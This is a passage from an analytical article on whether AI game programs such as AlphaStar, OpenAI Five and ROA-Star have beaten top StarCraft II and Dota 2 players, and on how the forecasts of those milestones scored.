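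A user in the same discussion wrote that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his keyboard shortcuts. This would slow down any professional, because players practise one layout for years until it becomes automatic. His lack of preparation time was probably at least as important.

One streamer at the event did better than Serral, the world champion, winning seven of his ten games. Like Serral, he had no warm-up and did not use his own equipment, but he played twice as many games and seemed to understand AlphaStar's habits by the end. Neither result is strong evidence by itself, since a given side in an even matchup would win at least four of five games about 19% of the time and at least seven of ten about 17% of the time. But the two results together are hard to explain with a single scale of skill, because the streamer was a weaker player than Serral.

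Serral's win shows a mistake that a patient opponent could exploit. AlphaStar's Terran army was good at stopping early Zerg attacks, but AlphaStar kept building the same army after Serral reached the powerful late-game units, until it lost.

### How far exploiter agents removed the flaws

DeepMind had designed its training to prevent such weaknesses. In January 2019 it acknowledged that professionals could easily provoke mistakes in earlier StarCraft programs, and said its training league would find the approaches least likely to go wrong. The exploiters in the ladder agents' league served the same purpose.

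Exploiters were good at attacking the weaknesses they could find, but they won less often against the main agents as training went on. The main agents may have had fewer flaws, or the remaining flaws may have been ones that exploiters could not learn to use. An exploiter starts as a copy of the network that imitates humans, which plays far below professional level, and it has a limited number of games to learn one effective attack. It will find a good early rush much more easily than a plan that needs 20 minutes of careful play.

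This could explain the game that Serral won. If no Zerg agent in the league became good at the late game, the Terran agent never had to learn to survive one. It also fits the ladder replays, because an agent that blocks its own base loses little if no opponent punishes it. Korzekwa judged from those replays that the agents tended not to learn defences against the kind of tactic MaNa had used, though he couldn't say whether this was a general problem or a result of limited training.

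OpenAI Five had no exploiters and lost only 42 games in the Arena, but this does not show that exploiters were unnecessary. Most Arena teams were much weaker than OpenAI Five, while the ladder matched AlphaStar with players close to its own level. A more informative test would measure how quickly a strong, well-prepared opponent could learn to beat each program, but neither company published one.

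### Which kind of winning does "beat" require?

OpenAI's 2017 bot lost more to particular tactics than at random, and so did OpenAI Five when it faced the team that beat it ten times. This kind of weakness gets worse as players learn about it. Suppose a program wins 95% of its games against people who have never seen it. If it loses the other 5% more or less at random, it will still win 95% after everyone has watched the replays. If it always loses to one tactic that 5% of newcomers happen to try, it will then win none.

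*At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, an online discussion, includes a scale for ranking programs. At one stage, a program outperforms people at normal play. At the next, people have found special tactics that beat it. At the last, it wins even against those tactics, as chess programs do. The person who proposed the scale put the BlizzCon version of AlphaStar in the middle, since it won normal games but lost to people who tailored their play to beating a program.

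Some people think that winning normal games is enough to count as beating professionals. Sport uses the word "beat" this way, and Guinness lists the 2017 bot as having beaten a champion even though visitors beat it within days. Scientific American reported that AlphaStar beat "all but the very best humans" because of its ladder results. On this view, the later defeats are slightly unfair to the program, because a human champion who loses to a new trick can practise against it, whereas OpenAI had frozen its program for the Arena. OpenAI needed only a small change to its training to deal with Pajkatt's magic wand.

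Others think a program has beaten the best players only if it keeps winning when they can prepare. Professionals study their opponents before tournaments, so a player with a flaw that anyone could use would not stay champion for long. One participant in the online discussion argued that human players therefore often choose a slightly weaker strategy that is harder to exploit, while training for the highest win rate gives a program little reason to do so. The situations in which a program loses matter because an opponent who can steer games towards them will turn a rare loss into a regular one.

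The same participant suggested reporting both the highest-ranked person a program beats more than 40% of the time and the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time. For a reliable player, these two people would be close in rank. For AlphaStar, the first might be Serral, based on five games, and the second a streamer ranked well below him, based on ten.

Both uses of the word are reasonable. The result of the match as it was played is enough to establish when a program first won a match against a professional. Judging whether AI had become better than people at the game requires the stricter sense, and by that standard none of these three systems had clearly succeeded.

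## Has any AI beaten the best players while seeing only the screen?

Apparently no AI has beaten the best players while seeing only the screen. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five read the game's data directly, and so did the strongest StarCraft II programs that followed them. One of these, ROA-Star, won a best-of-three match against the world's second-ranked Protoss professional and then lost the rematch. The first programs to learn from simplified pictures of the game, in 2017, did not win a full game against the easiest built-in opponent. In November 2025, Elon Musk challenged the world champions of League of Legends to play his company's AI, which would see the game only through a camera, but the match had no date as of April 2026.

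### What the screen condition adds

In the 2016 survey's question, the AI gets only "a video of the screen". It has to work out from the picture what AlphaStar received as data, such as each unit's type and health. This is hard because StarCraft II draws its maps in perspective, so the same unit looks smaller near the top of the screen, and units in a crowd hide each other.

The program also has to move the camera, as AlphaStar's ladder agents did. Moving the camera was the most common action in the 800,000 human games that Vinyals and colleagues used in 2017, making up 43% of all actions.

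The survey's wording covers only what the program sees, so it doesn't strictly require a mouse and keyboard. But a program without a list of units has to select units and targets by pointing at places on the screen, much as a human does. Software could still move the pointer faster and more precisely than a hand.

### The simplified pictures of 2017

The research tools that DeepMind and Blizzard released in August 2017 offered two ways to connect a program to StarCraft II. One was a raw interface, which listed all visible units, with no camera, and accepted orders to each unit individually. Vinyals and colleagues considered this "cheating" in comparisons with humans.

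The other interface was a compromise between the list and the real screen. It split the picture into feature layers, grids that each showed one property, such as who owned the unit at each point or how much health it had. One set of layers covered the camera's view in detail, and another covered the whole map coarsely. The view was from directly above, so a unit appeared the same size wherever it was. The researchers played the game this way and found that 64 by 64 grids were enough for a human to select and control small units.

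Programs using the layers chose from about 300 types of action, such as moving the selected units to a point on the screen, which a human would do with a key press and a click. They acted about 180 times a minute. They still had to move the camera and select units, but the interface removed most of the difficulty of recognising them.

Vinyals and colleagues first tested learning programs on seven mini-games that each isolate one skill. Every program trained for 600 million steps. The table compares average scores.

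| Mini-game | Random actions | Best trained agent | DeepMind's game tester (a novice) | Grandmaster player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a unit to a marker | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Collect minerals with two units | 17 | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| Find and kill weak enemies | 4 | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| Fight stronger enemies (Roaches) | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| Fight a mixed group (Zerglings and Banelings) | 23 | 96 | 729 | 727 |
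| Gather as many resources as possible | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| Build as many soldiers as possible | under 1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The agents did about as well as the novice, or better, at moving and at two of the fights, but they were far behind at building soldiers, which requires constructing buildings in the right order. Trying many untrained networks and keeping the best one gave an average of 8 soldiers, more than any trained agent.

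None of the agents won a full game against the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful one played Terran, whose buildings can fly, and avoided defeat by lifting them out of reach until the game ended in a draw at the 30-minute limit. When the researchers rewarded the agents for the game's running score instead of the result, most kept their first workers mining and built nothing else.

The pictures were probably not the main cause of this failure. In DeepMind's later experiments, an agent that received a list of units but learned without human games was also weaker than the "very easy" built-in opponent. Both agents had to discover long sequences of useful actions by trial and error.

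Vinyals and colleagues planned to add the game's real images in a later release. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) reports that the tools could by then supply a rendered picture as well as the layers. Researchers could therefore have worked from images, but the teams that tried to match professionals kept using the game's data.

### The programs that followed AlphaStar

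The Chinese company Tencent built TStarBot-X in 2020 with far less computing power than AlphaStar used. When its researchers copied DeepMind's league at this smaller scale, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early Zerg attacks. They got more variety by training exploiters on particular human strategies and wrote a few rules into the training, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing an enemy flyer. The final program played only Zerg against Zerg, on one map, and did not have to use a camera. It averaged 232 actions per minute and peaked at 609.

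The Chinese AI company SenseTime demonstrated its program DI-star in June 2022. SenseTime (2022) claimed that DI-star had reached parity with top professionals "in multiple games" after five weeks of training, but gave no scores and named no opponents. Zhou Hang, who had predicted in 2020 that AI would beat the best players in about three years, was by then leading the company's game AI research.

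Other statements from the project were more modest. According to the public version's documentation, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the program plays at Master or Grandmaster level and only plays Zerg against Zerg. The developers also kept it on an old version of StarCraft II because a March 2022 update had greatly changed its performance, whereas human professionals have to adapt to such updates. In another article about the demonstration, SenseTime acknowledged that the program's strength varied considerably between races and that AI did not yet understand the game better than humans.

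StarCraft Commander (SCC), another Chinese program, beat Grandmaster players in test matches and top professionals at a live event, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Game AI*, ShanghaiTech University's announcement of a talk by SCC's developers. But SCC had no limit on its speed and acted much faster than humans, according to *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the Tencent paper that introduced ROA-Star.

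The evidence for ROA-Star is the best of the four. Its developers wanted to fix two weaknesses in AlphaStar. First, AlphaStar rarely scouted, so it often noticed unusual strategies too late. In its published ladder games, Grandmaster players had beaten it easily with strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive towers next to the enemy's base. Second, its exploiters, the agents trained to find its flaws, became less able to do so as training went on.

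To make exploiters more useful, Huang and colleagues gave most of them a specific human build order to learn. Some got build orders that the main agent already won with often, and refined them until they exposed mistakes in the main agent's unit control. Others got build orders that the main agent carried out badly, which forced it to face strategies it had hardly explored.

To encourage scouting, the researchers trained a second network to predict the opponent's hidden buildings, units and research. They measured its error as

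H = −Σᵢ yᵢ log Pᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for each correct description of the opponent and 0 for each wrong one, and Pᵢ is the probability the network gave to it. The agent earned a reward when H fell within the next 30 seconds. It therefore learned to send units where they would reveal the most about the opponent's plan.

For comparison, the team trained its own copy of AlphaStar for ten days with the same computing power, then tested both main agents against every agent saved in either league. The AlphaStar copy won 1% of its games against its hardest opponent, compared with 44% for ROA-Star. These were short runs with Tencent's reconstruction of AlphaStar, so they show that the new method helps at that scale, but not that ROA-Star would have beaten DeepMind's agents.

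The table shows the published results of the two Tencent programs against humans. The Protoss rankings come from Aligulac.

| Program | Opponent | Games won and lost by the program |
|---|---|---|
| TStarBot-X | Two Master players, both playing Zerg instead of their usual races | 24–0 |
| TStarBot-X | Two Grandmaster players | 11–1 |
| ROA-Star | Jieshi, 19th among Protoss professionals | 10–10 |
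| ROA-Star | Cyan, 25th | 12–8 |
| ROA-Star | MacSed, 39th | 10–10 |
| ROA-Star | herO, 2nd | 3–2 (a 2–0 win, then a 1–2 loss) |

The Grandmaster who won a game against TStarBot-X said it was bad at doing several things at once and at dealing with opponents who did. AlphaStar's camera agent showed a similar weakness when MaNa raided its base.

ROA-Star came closer than earlier programs to being tested against professionals who had time to study it. Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed each played ten games, waited a week and played ten more. They could watch replays between games, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star was ahead of all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned. Jieshi and MacSed started behind and finished level, so they must have won more than half of their later games. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat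 ROA-Star consistently. That is true of the 20 games each professional played, but the trend suggests that they might have pulled ahead with more practice.

Huang and colleagues also call ROA-Star superhuman, but their results don't support that. It won 32 of 60 games against three good professionals, about what one would expect from another good professional. Its speed limit was also fairly loose, allowing an action every three frames, or about 450 a minute, compared with 264 for AlphaStar's ladder agents. In practice, it averaged under 240 actions a minute, with peaks below 800.

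herO was probably one of the ten best players in the world. In 2019, MaNa's 12th place among Protoss players put him 38th overall, so second place would correspond to roughly sixth. But none of these programs is reported to have beaten a top-ten player under tournament conditions. herO's games were two short test matches with 100 dollars for each match he won, and ROA-Star played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction. In a tournament, it would have faced all three races on several maps.

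### Language models and the built-in opponent

More recent research has used language models to play StarCraft II. In *Adaptive Command* (2025), a language model adjusts the strategy of a game-playing program during the match. A model that works only with text needs other software to describe the game in words, so it is further from seeing only the screen than programs that used the feature layers of 2017. Models that also accept images could in principle look at the screen directly. One such system, which *Adaptive Command* cites, plays the adventure game *Red Dead Redemption II*, but its story has no professional opponents.

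No language model is known to have beaten a StarCraft II professional. Researchers often test programs against the game's built-in opponent instead, and a win over it can sound more impressive than it is. The built-in opponent has ten levels, and the top three cheat by receiving extra resources or seeing more of the map. A new player usually needs several hours of experience with such games to beat the "medium" level.

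Even the highest levels of the game's built-in AI are far below professional strength. *TStarBots* (2018) describes an earlier Tencent program that, with the help of hand-written rules, consistently beat every level, including those that cheat. It won some informal games against humans in the Diamond and Platinum leagues, two and three leagues below Grandmaster, but did not dominate. The version of TStarBot-X trained only to imitate humans won 90% of its games against the "elite" level but still lost some to Platinum players.

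### The challenge to the League of Legends champions

The clearest public proposal to test an AI that sees only the screen came from Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reports that in November 2025 he challenged T1, the South Korean team that had just won the League of Legends world championship, to play Grok 5 in 2026. League of Legends is a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2. Many consider T1's Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok the greatest player in its history.

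Grok 5 would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with the equivalent of 20/20 vision. It would react and click no faster than a human. These terms are stricter than those of the 2016 survey, which set no limit on speed.

T1 accepted on social media, and in December 2025 Faker said he believed his team would win. In April 2026, NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話* covered a television discussion between Faker and Lee Sedol, who had lost to AlphaGo ten years earlier. Lee warned that the match would be extremely dangerous for Faker unless the AI's reactions were limited. Faker replied that the two sides would agree on a limit, because a program that dodged every attack instantly would make the match meaningless.

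That limit could be hard to settle. OpenAI slowed OpenAI Five's reactions to about 200 milliseconds, but some of its play still looked impossible for humans.

International Business Times reported in April 2026 that the match had no confirmed date. Some unusually successful accounts on the Korean server were rumoured to belong to an AI in training, but xAI had not confirmed this. The challenge had not yet produced any evidence of what Grok could do. It is also a poor guide to what xAI expected, because Musk used it to recruit people to build the system.

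### Why the large laboratories stopped

Vinyals wrote in 2016 that DeepMind's programs would ultimately play from pixels, but DeepMind ended the project without publicly attempting this at full scale. It considered the StarCraft II challenge complete once AlphaStar reached Grandmaster. When it announced that result, DeepMind (2019) described games like StarCraft as "an excellent training ground" for methods that could later handle complex real-world problems. On this view, winning under stricter conditions is worthwhile only if it teaches researchers something they can use elsewhere.

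OpenAI likewise saw no need to replace its Dota 2 scripts once it considered the program superhuman. Neither company said it had tried and failed to beat professionals from the screen alone, or that it considered this too difficult.

The extra computing required may have been another reason, though this is an inference. With the simplified layers, the 2017 tools ran a full-size map at 200 to 700 game steps a second on one processor thread, or roughly 9 to 31 times normal speed. Drawing the full three-dimensional picture for every observation would take more computing, and AlphaStar's training ran 16,000 matches at once for each agent. That extra computing would go toward extracting information that the game's data already provided.

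The lack of a win from the screen is therefore weak evidence that such a win was impossible. A loss by a well-funded laboratory after a year of trying would be much stronger evidence. Some evidence suggests the task was within reach. AlphaStar's ladder agents already coped with a camera view, and ROA-Star was competitive with strong professionals after less than a quarter of AlphaStar's training steps. A developer could also use the game's own data to label as many training images as it needed, so recognising units was probably not the hardest part.

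But nobody has shown that these abilities work together. ROA-Star needed the exact data and a single map to match professionals, and it would have lost more games if it had misread the screen. Even a program that read the screen perfectly would have to win half its games against the very best players, which no program has clearly done on the full game with any kind of input.

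## Did the forecasts come true?

Forecasts that AI would soon beat a professional StarCraft player came true in December 2018, when AlphaStar did so. No program is known to have met the stricter forecasts about the very best players. The 2016 survey's forecast is harder to judge because it was about what a laboratory could do, and people have disagreed about whether it came true. For Dota 2, Metaculus users were confident that OpenAI Five would win at The International in 2018, but it lost both games.

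The table below shows how each StarCraft forecast turned out, judged by its own wording. *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat* and SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050's question about the ten best players both come from Metaculus.

| Forecast | Made | Condition | Verdict | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Kyung-joong: several years away | March 2016 | A win in StarCraft like AlphaGo's in Go | True, but vague | AI beat a professional in under three years, but has not clearly beaten the best player |
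| 2016 survey: 50% within five years | May–June 2016 | A lab could match the best players from a video of the screen | Disputed | Nobody has done it, but a lab may have been able to |
| Brundage: 50% | January 2017 | AI beats a professional by the end of 2018 | Happened | DeepMind announced it in January 2019 |
| Brundage: 60% | January 2017 | One of the top three bots in the annual contest uses deep learning | Did not happen | The wording was ambiguous, and such a bot came fourth |
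| Byun Hyun Woo: not in his lifetime | 2017 | AI beats a professional | False within two years | He may have been thinking of champions like himself |
| Dave Churchill: five to ten years | 2017 | AI beats professionals | Too late | If he meant the best players, his range runs to 2027 |
| Song Byung-gu: less than three to four years | October 2017 | Humans start losing if large companies invest | True within 14 months | None |
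| Jung Han-min: humans never win again | October 2017 | Bots get decision-making like AlphaGo's | False | AlphaStar worked differently from AlphaGo |
| Anonymous Slashdot commenter | 2017 | AI beats any human by 27 November 2020 | Not shown | Few top players ever faced AlphaStar |
| Metaculus: median August 2019 | By January 2019 | An "impressive defeat" of a professional | Happened on 24 January 2019 | What counts as impressive |
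| Korzekwa's respondents: median two years | January–February 2019 | Clearly better than the best players, from pixels and at human speed | Did not happen by early 2021 | Korzekwa thought he had worded the question loosely |
| Metaculus: later than 30 November 2023 | From November 2019 | AI beats a top-ten player | Correct | Two informal results against top players |
| Zhou Hang: about three years | July 2020 | AI beats the best players | Not shown by July 2023 | The same two results |

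### The first win over a professional

Brundage's forecast required only that an AI system beat a professional by the end of 2018, and AlphaStar beat two that December, TLO on the 12th and MaNa on the 19th. Jones, in *DeepMind’s AI Shows Itself to Be a World-Beating World Builder*, puts TLO 42nd in the world at the end of that year, so he was clearly a professional. However, TLO had carpal tunnel syndrome and was not playing his usual race, so MaNa's defeat fulfils the forecast more convincingly.

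The forecast came true with 12 days to spare, even if only MaNa's match counts, because it was about when a professional would lose, not when the public would find out. The public heard about these matches only on 24 January 2019, as Newcomb reported that day. Brundage had turned the forecast into a bet, and when he reviewed his forecasts in January 2018, he wrote that the event had not happened, "at least based on public information". Anyone who settled the bet using only public information on 1 January 2019 would have paid the wrong person.

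Metaculus used the date of the announcement, which came six and a half months before the community's median. If it had used the date of TLO's defeat, the gap would have been almost eight months.

One could also object that the win wasn't impressive, since AlphaStar's speed probably played a large part in it, and wait instead for the slower ladder agents. DeepMind published their Grandmaster result on 30 October 2019, 12 weeks after the community's median and well inside the middle half of its forecast, which ran from January 2019 to July 2020. The community forecast was therefore reasonable by either standard, and closer by the stricter one.

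### How far AlphaStar was from the best players

AI Impacts dates professional-level StarCraft play to 2018, though it does not consider the 2016 survey's forecast fulfilled. Korzekwa (2020) bases the date on AlphaStar's defeat of MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. He cautions that this does not make AlphaStar the stronger player in general, and that it would compare less favourably if it could not give commands faster than a human. He calls the level "high professional" in his summary, but in a table he labels the period from 1998 to 2018 "beginner to superhuman". "Superhuman" is too strong, given his own cautions and AlphaStar's later losses on the ladder.

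Dave Churchill, who reviewed the AlphaStar paper before publication, says in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II* that DeepMind had beaten "low-tier professional human players". He says the program had "a long way to go" before it could face "the LeBron James of StarCraft". He also expected it to need new training for every map added to the game, while humans adapt much faster.

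This is a little harsh on the December results, since MaNa ranked around 38th in the world, but it seems fair for the players AlphaStar met on the ladder. It also fits Vinyals's estimate that 50 to 100 people could still beat the program. A player ranked around 75th is a very good professional who would rarely win a major tournament. Churchill was still impressed, most of all that AlphaStar could handle the whole game, since earlier programs had mastered only one or two elements of StarCraft.

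Jon Dodge called the same result "essentially" superhuman in Scientific American, and was probably comparing AlphaStar with players in general. Both descriptions are defensible, but whether forecasts about "the best players" came true depends on Churchill's comparison.

The Metaculus question about the top ten closed on 30 November 2023 and resolved on 12 December as "later than" the closing date. That resolution seems right, because neither of the two AI wins that might have counted came in a serious match under normal conditions, though a looser definition of "defeat" could have reversed it. AlphaStar beat Serral 4–1 at BlizzCon, but he did not have his own equipment, and the match took place two weeks before the question opened. ROA-Star later won a short test match against herO, who was probably in the top ten, but lost the rematch.

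Korzekwa's respondents set an even higher standard. Their median date was early 2021 and their average date was around the end of 2022, but no program is known to have met their conditions by October 2026. In September 2019, Korzekwa still thought the survey's similar date of 2021 was reasonable, because people who knew more about machine learning gave him the impression that playing from the screen was "not out of reach".

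### The Dota 2 forecasts

*These five algorithms worked together to beat humans at a video game* (World Economic Forum, 2018) reported that when OpenAI announced its aim of beating professionals at The International, its program had beaten only amateurs, under restricted rules. Two Metaculus questions covered the event. *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches* had 48 forecasters, and *Will OpenAI Five win the first of its DotA 2 matches* had 39.

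| Forecast | Made | Condition | Verdict | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's aim | June 2018 | Beat a professional team at The International | Not met: it lost both games | An aim is not a prediction |
| Metaculus: 89% | 2018 | Win most of its matches there | No | None |
| Metaculus: 69% | 2018 | Win the first match there | No | None |
| Irpan | 14 April 2019 | Players find a surprise strategy that the program handles badly | True: one team won ten games in a row | Few others could copy the method |
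| Johan "N0tail" Sundstein | April 2019 | OG would win at least one of five games, and win reliably over 50 | Nobody tested it | None |

The two community forecasts are not very consistent with each other. A program with a 69% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 77% of the time, well below 89%. Different groups made the forecasts, and the question about the first match was open only briefly, so its forecasters may have had newer information.

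Forecasters who answered after 5 August knew that OpenAI Five had just beaten a team of commentators and former professionals. They did not know that Team Secret, a current professional team, beat OpenAI Five in private four days later. The match conditions do not explain its losses, since WIN.gg reports that a third party chose the heroes to make the first match even and that a coin flip decided the sides.

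Both questions depended on the same two games, so the community's two misses count as one mistake. An event with an 11% chance happens about one time in nine, so a single miss at 89% does not prove that the forecasters were overconfident. They were probably more wrong about the timing than about the program's potential, because it beat the professionals of Team Lithium in private only six weeks after The International.

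In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG. Berner and colleagues describe this as the first time an AI system had defeated the world champions of an esport. The Metaculus questions above covered only the 2018 event, so they give no probability for this win.

Irpan was right that players would find a strategy that worked in the public games that followed. He was wrong that the number of attempts would matter more than the players' skill, because the players who won were far better than most of the public.

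N0tail's confident prediction that OG would learn to beat the program is plausible for a similar reason. He told an interviewer that it had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, and the team that won ten games in a row relied partly on invisibility. But OpenAI never gave OG 50 games, so his prediction remains an informed guess.

### Did the survey's StarCraft task become feasible?

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked which of the 2016 survey's 32 tasks AI had achieved. A task counted as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, so Levermore treated tasks that labs had publicly achieved by February 2023 as feasible by February 2022, five and a half years after the survey. He concluded that AI had achieved 10 tasks, while the surveyed researchers' answers implied about 9.

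The first version of his analysis, published on 1 March 2023, included StarCraft among the ten. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that, as far as he knew, AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions, and that he had seen no progress since 2019. He accepted that a year of concerted effort might change this, but thought the idea speculative.

Levermore replied that "the best human players" could mean professionals in general, whom he believed AlphaStar beat more than half the time, or the very best individuals. He decided that the second reading was more natural, and on 3 March he changed StarCraft to unmet. He wrongly believed that AlphaStar had reached a top-20 score and had won two-thirds of its games against a handicapped Serral. Its best agent ranked about 63rd on the European server, and AlphaStar won four of the five games against Serral. These errors don't affect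 the verdict, because AlphaStar read the game's data directly and would have failed the survey's screen condition even if it had been the strongest player in the world.

Another commenter thought the verdict could reasonably go either way. DeepMind had slowed AlphaStar down because a program that wins by being fast is uninteresting, but the survey set no speed limit. A lab could have removed DeepMind's limit and trained a second program to convert the screen image into the kind of data AlphaStar used. On this view, the task may have been feasible even though nobody completed it.

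This objection fits the survey's definition better than Levermore's rule does, because participants were asked to ignore whether any lab would choose to do the task. Levermore acknowledged that his rule probably undercounted. The suggestion about the screen is plausible, but the one about speed is less certain. Agents that DeepMind trained without a speed limit were about 150 Elo points weaker than agents with the ladder limit. But those were short training runs with other agents as opponents, and the faster agents of December 2018 had beaten MaNa 5–0. These results don't show how an unrestricted program would have done against a well-prepared Serral.

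The word "feasible" caused the same trouble for another task. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) considered whether AI could beat professional testers at all Atari games. DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on the usual 57 games, but hundreds of others exist. Researchers had picked 50 of the 57 semi-randomly, so Grace reasoned that a lab could probably master the remaining games for the same console within a year. She concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible. Three years later, Levermore marked it as unmet.

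In the same post, Grace thought AI was "close" on StarCraft, but that as far as she knew the prediction had not been "exactly resolved as stated". Her reasoning about Atari is harder to apply here. Going from 57 Atari games to several hundred means doing more of the same, but to complete the survey's task, AlphaStar would have had to read the screen and also beat people who were still clearly better than it.

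A lack of public success is stronger evidence that a task is infeasible when labs have seriously tried it. The survey's participants gave a 90% chance that AI could beat the best humans at *Angry Birds* within six years. Levermore marked this as unmet too, but thought the main reason was that no lab had seriously tried. Several well-funded labs did try to beat StarCraft professionals, and none clearly beat the very best. Their results count somewhat against feasibility, though none is known to have made a full attempt with unlimited speed.

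So no one has publicly achieved the task, and nobody can say with confidence whether it was feasible by mid-2021. A 50% chance still seems a reasonable answer to the question as the survey asked it. If the task is still infeasible in late 2026, that would not be very surprising, because both methods that Zhang and colleagues used to combine the answers put the date by which it had a 75% chance of being feasible in 2027 or later.

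### Scoring the forecasts

Brundage graded his own forecasts with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 if she exaggerates and says 90%.

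The Dota forecasts did badly. The 89% forecast had a squared error of 0.79 (0.89²) and the 69% forecast 0.48, while a 50% forecast would have had 0.25 each time. With Brundage's 50% forecast for StarCraft, which also scored 0.25, his corrected overall score is 0.21. On Metaculus's own baseline score, where an uninformed forecaster gets 0 and higher is better, the community scored 22.5 on the first StarCraft question, −142.5 on most of the Dota matches and −116.3 on the first Dota match.

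Levermore gave the survey's participants a Brier score of 0.21 across all 32 tasks. For each task, he used the median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and took the highest of these probabilities whose date had passed after five and a half years. If none had passed, he used 10%. StarCraft's dates were 2, 5 and 10 years, so its forecast was 50%. It therefore costs

(0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 if unmet, and (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 if met.

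The argument over StarCraft thus made no difference to the score. Levermore did revise the overall score from 0.19 to 0.21 on 3 March, but only because he changed another task, explaining a game-playing program's moves to a layman, from unmet to met. The participants had given that task a 10% chance, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks.

Levermore considered 0.21 fairly good. He calculated that the score would have been 0.26 or 0.27 if the participants had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. This suggests that they were about right on the overall pace. The score is weaker evidence that they knew which tasks would come first, because giving every task a 31% chance (10 out of 32) would also have scored 0.21, although nobody knew that percentage in advance. Levermore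 also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks and got 0.31, but he did this only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

His rounding also loses information. A straight line between 50% at five years and 90% at ten gives the StarCraft milestone a 54% chance of being met within five and a half years. The squared error is then 0.29 if the milestone is judged unmet and 0.21 if it is judged met, so the verdict slightly affects the score.

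At the ten-year mark, which passed in mid-2026, the researchers' forecast depends much more on how the survey asked the question and how the answers are combined. The last row of the table is an estimate based on the published 50% and 75% dates.

| Forecast for mid-2026 | Chance | Cost if unmet | Cost if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities framing | 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Fixed-years framing, according to AI Impacts | 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
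| Fixed-years framing, according to Zhang and colleagues | 55% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average of everyone's curves, as in the paper by Grace and colleagues | about 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If only public achievements count, the task is unmet and the first group did very badly on it, but that group did almost perfectly if a lab could have done the task. Under Levermore's rule, a lab would still have until mid-2027 to show that the task was feasible at the ten-year mark. Either way, a single task with about a dozen answers in each framing is too little to judge how well researchers forecast.
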